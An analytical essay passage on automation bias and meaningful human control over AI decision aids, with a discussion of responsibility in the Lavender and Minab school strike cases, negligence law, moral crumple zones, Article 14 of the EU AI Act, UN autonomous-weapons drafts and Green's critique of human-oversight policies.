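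Organisations can also make the problem worse. Tsamados and colleagues warn that when operators who have lost skill and attention fail to intervene, the organisation may respond by automating more. *Meaning-less Human Control* argues that decades of air-defence practice have made a reduced role for operators seem normal and appropriate. If so, a military could gradually lower its standard for appropriate human control and still sincerely report that it meets that standard.

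Group control also makes tracing harder. If one office sets the targets, another tests the software and a third chooses the area, each may assume that the others have understood the risks. The tracing condition still requires at least one person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. If nobody does, how courts and armies should assign blame is a separate legal question.

### Whether accommodation restores control

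Accommodation can increase an operator's control by making it easier to respond to a reason. If the screen displays the civilian identification signal next to the word "hostile", an operator who would not have looked for the signal can take it into account. Designers can also reduce the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions to match what people are able to supervise, as *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests. In air defence, however, a slower response may let a missile through.

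Other designs improve decisions by steering the operator. For example, a display that exaggerates the aid's confidence can lead an operator who underrates the aid to the correct conclusion. Tracking improves because the team's decision responds better to the evidence. But the operator now has a false belief about the aid's reliability, and so lacks the understanding that tracing requires. The designer may have that understanding, and tracing requires only one person who does. Some of the control has therefore moved from the operator to the designer, and the organisation should record that the designer holds it.

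If a design steers operators, their decisions may not be their own. Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not count actions that result from manipulation as a person's own, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include "strong nudging" among such cases. They do not say exactly where ordinary influence becomes strong nudging, and some influence is unavoidable because every screen has to show something first. One reasonable test is whether operators know how the design influences them, could still decide differently, and would accept the influence for their own reasons. A display of relevant evidence can pass this test more easily than a secretly altered number.

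A machine can also weaken human control by determining which decisions reach a person. Van Diggelen suggests that software could recognise morally sensitive decisions and leave them to a person. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are morally sensitive and the software recognises 90% of them. A person then handles 45, and the machine settles the other five without anyone noticing. Better judgement by the operator would not help with those five. Random checks of the decisions the software made would at least show how often this happens.

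### Teammate or tool

Researchers disagree about whether to design such machines as teammates. Van Diggelen argues that supervision gives people the dull, time-consuming job of being a failsafe, whereas a machine designed as a teammate could adapt to them and redistribute tasks as the situation changes. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, add that complete control is impossible in open environments, and that tracking and tracing do not fully address moment-to-moment problems. They want machines to be "responsive", for example by detecting when a person has missed a signal or by warning that a task is beyond them.

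Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson rejected this language in a 2023 paper, *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* They argue that collaborators are roughly equals who can choose their goals and take responsibility for them. A machine may select how to pursue a goal, but people always choose the goal, and their interests may differ from those of the person who works with the machine. Calling a company's software a "co-worker" hides this. Wood agrees that machines do not decide or act in the full sense and prefers to say that they execute processes.

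The two sides disagree less about responsibility than these terms suggest, since Van Diggelen also insists that people must make all the moral decisions in a team. In practice, they disagree about whom the machine serves. One of Chiou and Lee's criteria for a responsive machine is that it should put shared goals, such as the commander's, above those of the person working with it. That may be right for a military, and it would help the system track the commander's reasons. But an operator who sees the machine as a loyal teammate may be less prepared for it to work against their own aims than one who sees it as the commander's tool.

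Wood and Rebera take a position between the two. They distinguish a system that a skilled operator is "richly teamed with" from one that is merely "used by" the operator, and compare the former to an animal that its handler knows well. A dog handler learns from small cues what the dog is about to do and when it is near its limits, without holding the dog responsible for anything. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a dog's habits change slowly while a software update can change a machine overnight, so an operator's familiarity with the machine may lead to misplaced trust.

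Calling a machine a "teammate" might encourage operators to question it as they would a colleague, or to trust it as they would a friend. A military could test this by giving crews the same aid, describing it as a teammate to half of them and as a tool to the rest, and measuring how often each group accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice.

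## Responsibility and legal duties of human overseers

When an operator follows a machine's wrong label and people die, the blame could fall on the operator, the commander who set the pace of work, the company that designed the screen, or the state. The commander, company and state may bear little responsibility if the operator's mistake was a freak event, but they bear more if it came from a well-known bias, because they could have planned for it. The operator's own responsibility is harder to judge, since a bias that most people share may partly excuse acting on it.

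### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues link a different fault to each form of automation bias. In the weak form, where the operator never checks accessible contrary evidence, the fault is plausibly negligence, a failure to take the care the job requires. In the strong form, where the operator sees the evidence and follows the machine anyway, the fault is deference, treating the machine as a higher authority. They object to deference because it interferes with people's ability to act on their own judgement and breaches a duty to use that judgement when the stakes are high. On this view, an operator who suppresses a well-founded doubt has failed in that duty even if the machine turns out to be right.

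Courts usually judge negligence by what a reasonable person in the same job would have done. This standard is hard to apply to errors caused by common biases. In the flight simulator experiment described earlier, 75% of the trained pilots followed a faulty automated checklist and shut down the wrong engine, and it is hard to argue that they all fell below the standard of a reasonable pilot.

Common practice is not always a defence, however. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the owners liable because radios were cheap and useful. This reasoning applies better to organisations than to operators, because an organisation can buy better equipment but an operator cannot extend their own attention span.

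The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the standard as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose moving the identification signal next to the aid's label would cost an air-defence force $1 million a year and cut the yearly chance of shooting down an airliner from 1% to 0.5%. If we value the loss of an airliner at $1 billion, the change saves an expected $5 million a year (0.005 × $1 billion), so the force would be negligent to leave the screen as it was. The calculation already includes the operator's bias, which is one reason the chance of harm is as high as 1%.

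Courts can rarely apply this test to armed forces. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and the companies that built the Vincennes's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed both claims because American law bars such suits over combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

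Medicine has more developed rules on professional negligence, but AI complicates them. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) ask when a validated AI system becomes so established and accessible that patients can reasonably expect a doctor to consider using it. After that point, a doctor could face blame both for ignoring a good system and for following it when it was wrong. They argue that meaningful oversight requires a person who is present, competent and able to judge independently of the machine's answer. Doctors cannot meet that standard if their hospital gives them no time to form an independent view.

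### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest operator often takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator, she argued, protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

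One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room went out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, whether or not the valve had closed. Operators took the unlit light to mean the valve was shut, but coolant was escaping through it. Early accounts stressed operator error, although the designers had given the operators a misleading indicator.

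The operator in a moral crumple zone may still have done something wrong. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, American safety investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a phone instead of the road, and that Uber had no adequate way of dealing with automation complacency. The company had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

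Elish's term "moral crumple zone" therefore fits best as a description of how blame is divided. Both the driver, who looked away, and the company, which relied on one person to watch a car that seldom needed help, were at fault. An investigator can check for a moral crumple zone by asking how much time, information and authority the operator had, and whether the operator's blame is in proportion to them. The tracing condition for meaningful human control similarly requires a responsible person with a real chance to act.

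### Deference that protects the decision-maker

Some people follow a machine that they do not trust, like the Canadian judges and lawyers who used risk-assessment software to protect themselves.

Simple arithmetic shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a score rates a defendant as high-risk, but the judge thinks the chance of a new offence is only 5%. If the judge releases the defendant and an offence follows, the press will report that the judge ignored a warning, which we count as 100 units of blame. The expected blame for releasing the defendant is then 0.05 × 100 = 5 units. The expected blame for detention is almost zero, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if free. A judge who cares only about avoiding blame will therefore follow the score even when the chance of an offence is very small.

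The court service could change the incentive to defer to the machine by requiring reasons for following a score as well as for rejecting one, and by reviewing a sample of both kinds of decision. If it punishes only people who override the machine, it has caused the deference and should bear much of the responsibility for the result.

### Lavender

*+972 Magazine*, an Israeli outlet, reported in April 2024 that the Israeli military had used the Lavender system to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The report drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, some of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the report as saying that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" early in the war, despite evidence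 that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports of approvals within seconds.

Who was at fault depends on which account is right. If *+972*'s sources were right, about ten of every 100 people the system marked were not militants. Checking that the target was a man would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. An officer who followed the procedure perfectly would therefore have approved most of the errors. According to the same report, the army authorised this procedure after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90% accurate. In that case, the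 wrongful deaths followed from a policy that accepted a known error rate, and the people who adopted it are the most responsible.

Jovchevski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion based on the lack of time. They classify deaths that result from hurried approvals as wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

The reported figures leave some doubt about how little time the officers had. One officer spoke of approving dozens of targets a day. Sixty targets at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes, so the length of the working day alone does not explain the haste. The officers may have had other work, orders to move quickly, or nothing further to look at. But if an officer was free to spend ten minutes on a file containing contrary evidence and chose not to, that officer was negligent as well.

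If the military's account is right and the rules required an independent examination, any officer who approved a target in 20 seconds broke those rules, which strengthens the case for individual negligence. It would also raise the question of whether supervisors noticed so many quick approvals. A log of how long each approval took and what the officer opened beforehand would settle much of this dispute, but the military has not published one.

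### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 dead. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets that day with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System.

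Press reports have given different weight to human and machine errors. In March, American officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which probably reflected a common human error. They added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

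Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, gives the fullest version of this explanation, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The school stood inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Military lawyers would have removed it from the list if anyone had identified the school. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have found the school, but analysts either missed this or failed to add it to the targeting database.

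According to a *Los Angeles Times* report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, investigators found two central failures. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information with each other.

In September, Bloomberg reported a wider set of causes, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these causes as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The headline is misleading because AI is only one of the four causes, and the Pentagon has published no such conclusion.

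The reports are compatible if people let the target list go out of date and later reviewers assumed that Maven's display was current. That assumption would be automation bias only if the reviewers had access to evidence against it. The analyst's note may not count, since it apparently sat in a system that reviewers did not see. The public internet listings are more likely to count. Failing to look for them would be weak automation bias, and plausibly negligent, if searching was a normal part of the job and reviewers had time for it. Strong automation bias would require a reviewer who knew about the school and approved the strike anyway, and no published account identifies one. O'Connor mentions reports of ignored warnings but does not say who received them.

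The pace of the campaign suggests one reason for missing a school. If a single person had approved all 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break, the time for each would have been:

24 × 60 × 60 / 1,000 = 86.4 seconds

This figure shows the scale of the task but does not measure how long anyone spent on Minab. Twenty approvers working 12 hours each would have had about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Giving each target an hour within a 12-hour shift would take 84 people. Albergotti also reports that reviewers would normally have looked over such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but the pace would still matter if the same reviewers had to cover the whole list in that time.

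The companies have said little that would settle the matter. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir saw no evidence that its software was at fault. According to Keating, Palantir has since upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. This is a form of accommodation, because the check no longer depends on a hurried reviewer wondering how old the data are. The upgrade suggests that Palantir could have provided the check sooner, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective.

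The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* makes this point about the military as well, noting that planners can choose which data such a platform uses and that the platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. If the system did use outdated data, the institute considers this a preventable configuration failure. The fault would then lie with whoever set up the system, perhaps months before the strike.

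Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Iran, and that a human makes the final decision (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The second statement may be accurate, but it shows how a moral crumple zone can form, because it directs attention to the last person in a long process, who may have had the least chance to discover the mistake. The Pentagon has since replaced Anthropic's AI, according to a Palantir executive (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Investigators may struggle to reconstruct the old model's influence unless someone kept records of its output.

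The Pentagon began investigating the strike in March and interviewed service members involved, but it delayed an intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* notes that the US military had still not accepted responsibility five months after the strike. The military had not released its findings by 26 November.

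### Bias in the law of war

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but most lawyers regard the duty to verify targets as binding on all states.

The duty requires only what is feasible, and an approver with 86 seconds can do very little, which may excuse that person. But a commander who schedules 1,000 strikes for one day is also planning attacks, and could feasibly have chosen fewer targets or assigned more reviewers. The duty can therefore also apply to the commander who created the time pressure.

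In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Anna Rosalie Greipl argues that lawyers usually imagine an ideal decision-maker who is rational, free of personal bias and in control of the technology. An institution that expects people to meet this ideal will tend to treat each biased decision as a personal failure. Greipl proposes that lawyers look at how people and machines influence each other throughout a system's life, from the decision to buy it to the review after its use. That would make it easier to ask whether the buyer or the designer had allowed for automation bias.

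War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who carelessly failed to check a target has usually not committed one, though a military court might still punish the officer for neglect of duty. An officer who saw strong signs that the target was a school and approved the strike anyway would be at greater risk of conviction, because some international judges have accepted recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians.

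Shereshevsky is more concerned about attacks that are lawful. The law permits armies to attack military targets but does not require them to attack every one, and in the past they often lacked the capacity to do so. Since AI removes that limit, Shereshevsky and the lawyer Yuval Shany discuss a stricter rule for strikes that rely on decision aids. The law could presume a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. A threshold would reduce the influence of anchoring or anger on how an officer weighs civilian lives. But the estimate of civilian harm could itself be biased, and an enemy might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

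### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law to mention automation bias by name. Article 14 requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems or put them on the market, which the Act calls providers, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and medicine.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what a high-risk AI system must enable an overseer to do. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, reject that output and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the Act calls automation bias. The list does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion.

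Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, the EU agreed amendments that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not have applied to Lavender or Maven.

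The awareness clause places a duty on the provider, but it is meant to change how the overseer thinks. It is a modest debiasing rule, because recognising a bias and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills. An overseer could be fully aware of automation bias and still follow a wrong recommendation.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier doubt that regulators can easily enforce the clause's duty to enable awareness, because awareness is a state of mind. They also point out that automation bias depends on the workplace as well as on design, but the clause addresses providers, who do not control the workplace. For example, a provider can supply a clear warning with its software, and an employer can then give staff only 30 seconds per case. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly, and suggest that the Act's forthcoming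 technical standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI.

Such standards could let regulators test compliance with the clause. For example, a provider might have to show that typical users reject at least a certain share of planted wrong recommendations and accept a certain share of correct ones. The law would then require a level of performance from the person and machine together, and companies could reach it through any combination of training and design.

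Other parts of the Act already take human bias into account. The general duty covers interface design. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Because the checks are separate, one person can catch the other's mistake.

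Laux notes that a strong right to override machines can conflict with safety. Some aircraft makers allow the automatic system to overrule the pilot to prevent human error. The European Parliament proposed that overseers should not interfere if this would increase risk or harm performance, but the final text of Article 14 does not include this limit. An overseer who rejects good advice may therefore comply with the article and still make the outcome worse.

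An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, shows another approach. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so organisations seemed able to avoid this restriction by having a person approve each result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court treated loan officers' deference to the score as a fact and placed duties on the company whose score decided the outcome, rather than requiring the officers to defer less.

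### Military declarations and the UN text

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on states to train personnel against automation bias. It also calls for rigorous testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly, but it does not connect these design measures with automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

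Diplomats have been drafting a text on autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons. One clause calls for measures to reduce automation bias among operators but lets states choose them, so a state could comply by giving operators a lecture or by redesigning their screens. Other provisions would limit a weapon's targets, its area and how long it operates. These provisions call on designers and commanders to plan for mistakes, including those an operator fails to catch.

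The draft covers weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. It would not apply to Lavender and Maven, which leave approval to a person, although automation bias has its most direct effect on people using decision aids like these.

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision places no duty on operators or designers, and the automation-bias clause could still be changed or removed.

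| Rule | Whose behaviour must change | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: awareness of automation bias | The overseer's, with the provider's help | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: interface, staffing and support | The provider's and the deploying organisation's | The same |
| EU AI Act: two separate checks of a biometric match | The deploying organisation's | The same, with exceptions |
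| Political Declaration: training against automation bias | The operator's | None |
| UN draft: reducing automation bias | The operator's, by measures each state chooses | None yet |
| UN draft: limits on targets, area and time | The designer's and the commander's | None yet |
| UN decision of 21 November 2026 | Nobody's yet, because it only starts the drafting | No duty on operators or designers |

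Two other efforts do not rely on the operator. Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026) describes a forum at the UN's disarmament research institute that will write voluntary guidelines for companies designing military AI. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog on 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people. A ban would avoid relying on an operator to stop such a weapon, but it would not cover decision aids.

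### Green's objection to oversight rules

The policy scholar Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such tools. Green's argument runs as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes and judge when to override it.
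2. Experiments show that people mostly cannot do this reliably.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.
5. Oversight rules therefore give false assurance and weaken accountability.

The third step is the most important because without it, ineffective oversight might be useless but not harmful. Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A minister who believes that staff will catch 90 of them expects ten to remain and approves the software. If staff actually catch 30, 70 people receive a wrong decision under a system that the minister would have rejected. Laux cites research by Aoki suggesting that the public could make this kind of mistake too, since people initially trusted an AI system more when researchers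 told them that a human was in the loop.

Green would require an agency, before using an algorithm, to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to present evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's justification. This would account for overseers' biases at the institutional level, since an agency could not rely on overseers who had failed in tests.

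One reply is that the second step depends on the task. People were better than an AI system at judging the factual statements it was least confident about, and the birdwatchers in an earlier example, with the AI's help, outperformed the AI alone. These cases weaken the general claim that people cannot oversee machines, but they support Green's demand for evidence, because without testing the teams, nobody could have known which would succeed.

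Laux accepts that overseers are fallible and tries to design rules that account for this. The rules draw on "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Citizens can trust a government partly because elections, courts and a free press are there in case officials fail or abuse their power. Laux applies six principles to the oversight of AI: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited powers for each institution, legal accountability and transparency. A benefits agency could, for example, appoint overseers for fixed terms, have several of them decide difficult cases and let courts review the result.

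Laux also distinguishes first-degree overseers, such as a judge with a risk score, who can influence a decision before it takes effect, from second-degree overseers, who check and correct decisions afterwards, for instance by reading the system's logs. Second-degree overseers avoid the time pressure of the original decision and may notice patterns that no single case reveals, such as an officer accepting 500 recommendations in a row. They also need protection from bad incentives, since an auditor whose employer wants good news may find few problems.

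Institutionalised distrust does not fully resolve Green's objection. Collective decisions help little if the overseers share a bias, and an agency would still have to measure whether its overseers catch errors. Laux presents the principles as general support for trustworthy oversight and does not claim that they would make AI free of risk. The two proposals are compatible if Green's test determines whether an organisation may use a system and Laux's principles govern how people oversee it afterwards.

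Armed forces present a harder problem because they keep so much secret. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks an AI tool's answer afterwards, and that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent civilian harm. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule (2026)* points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians.

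A stop rule would not depend on an operator noticing their own bias. A general pause might leave forces exposed during a war, but a narrower rule could suspend only strikes on fixed targets whose intelligence nobody had recently checked. By O'Connor's figures, American and Israeli forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war with Iran, roughly 12,000 of them after the day of the Minab strike.
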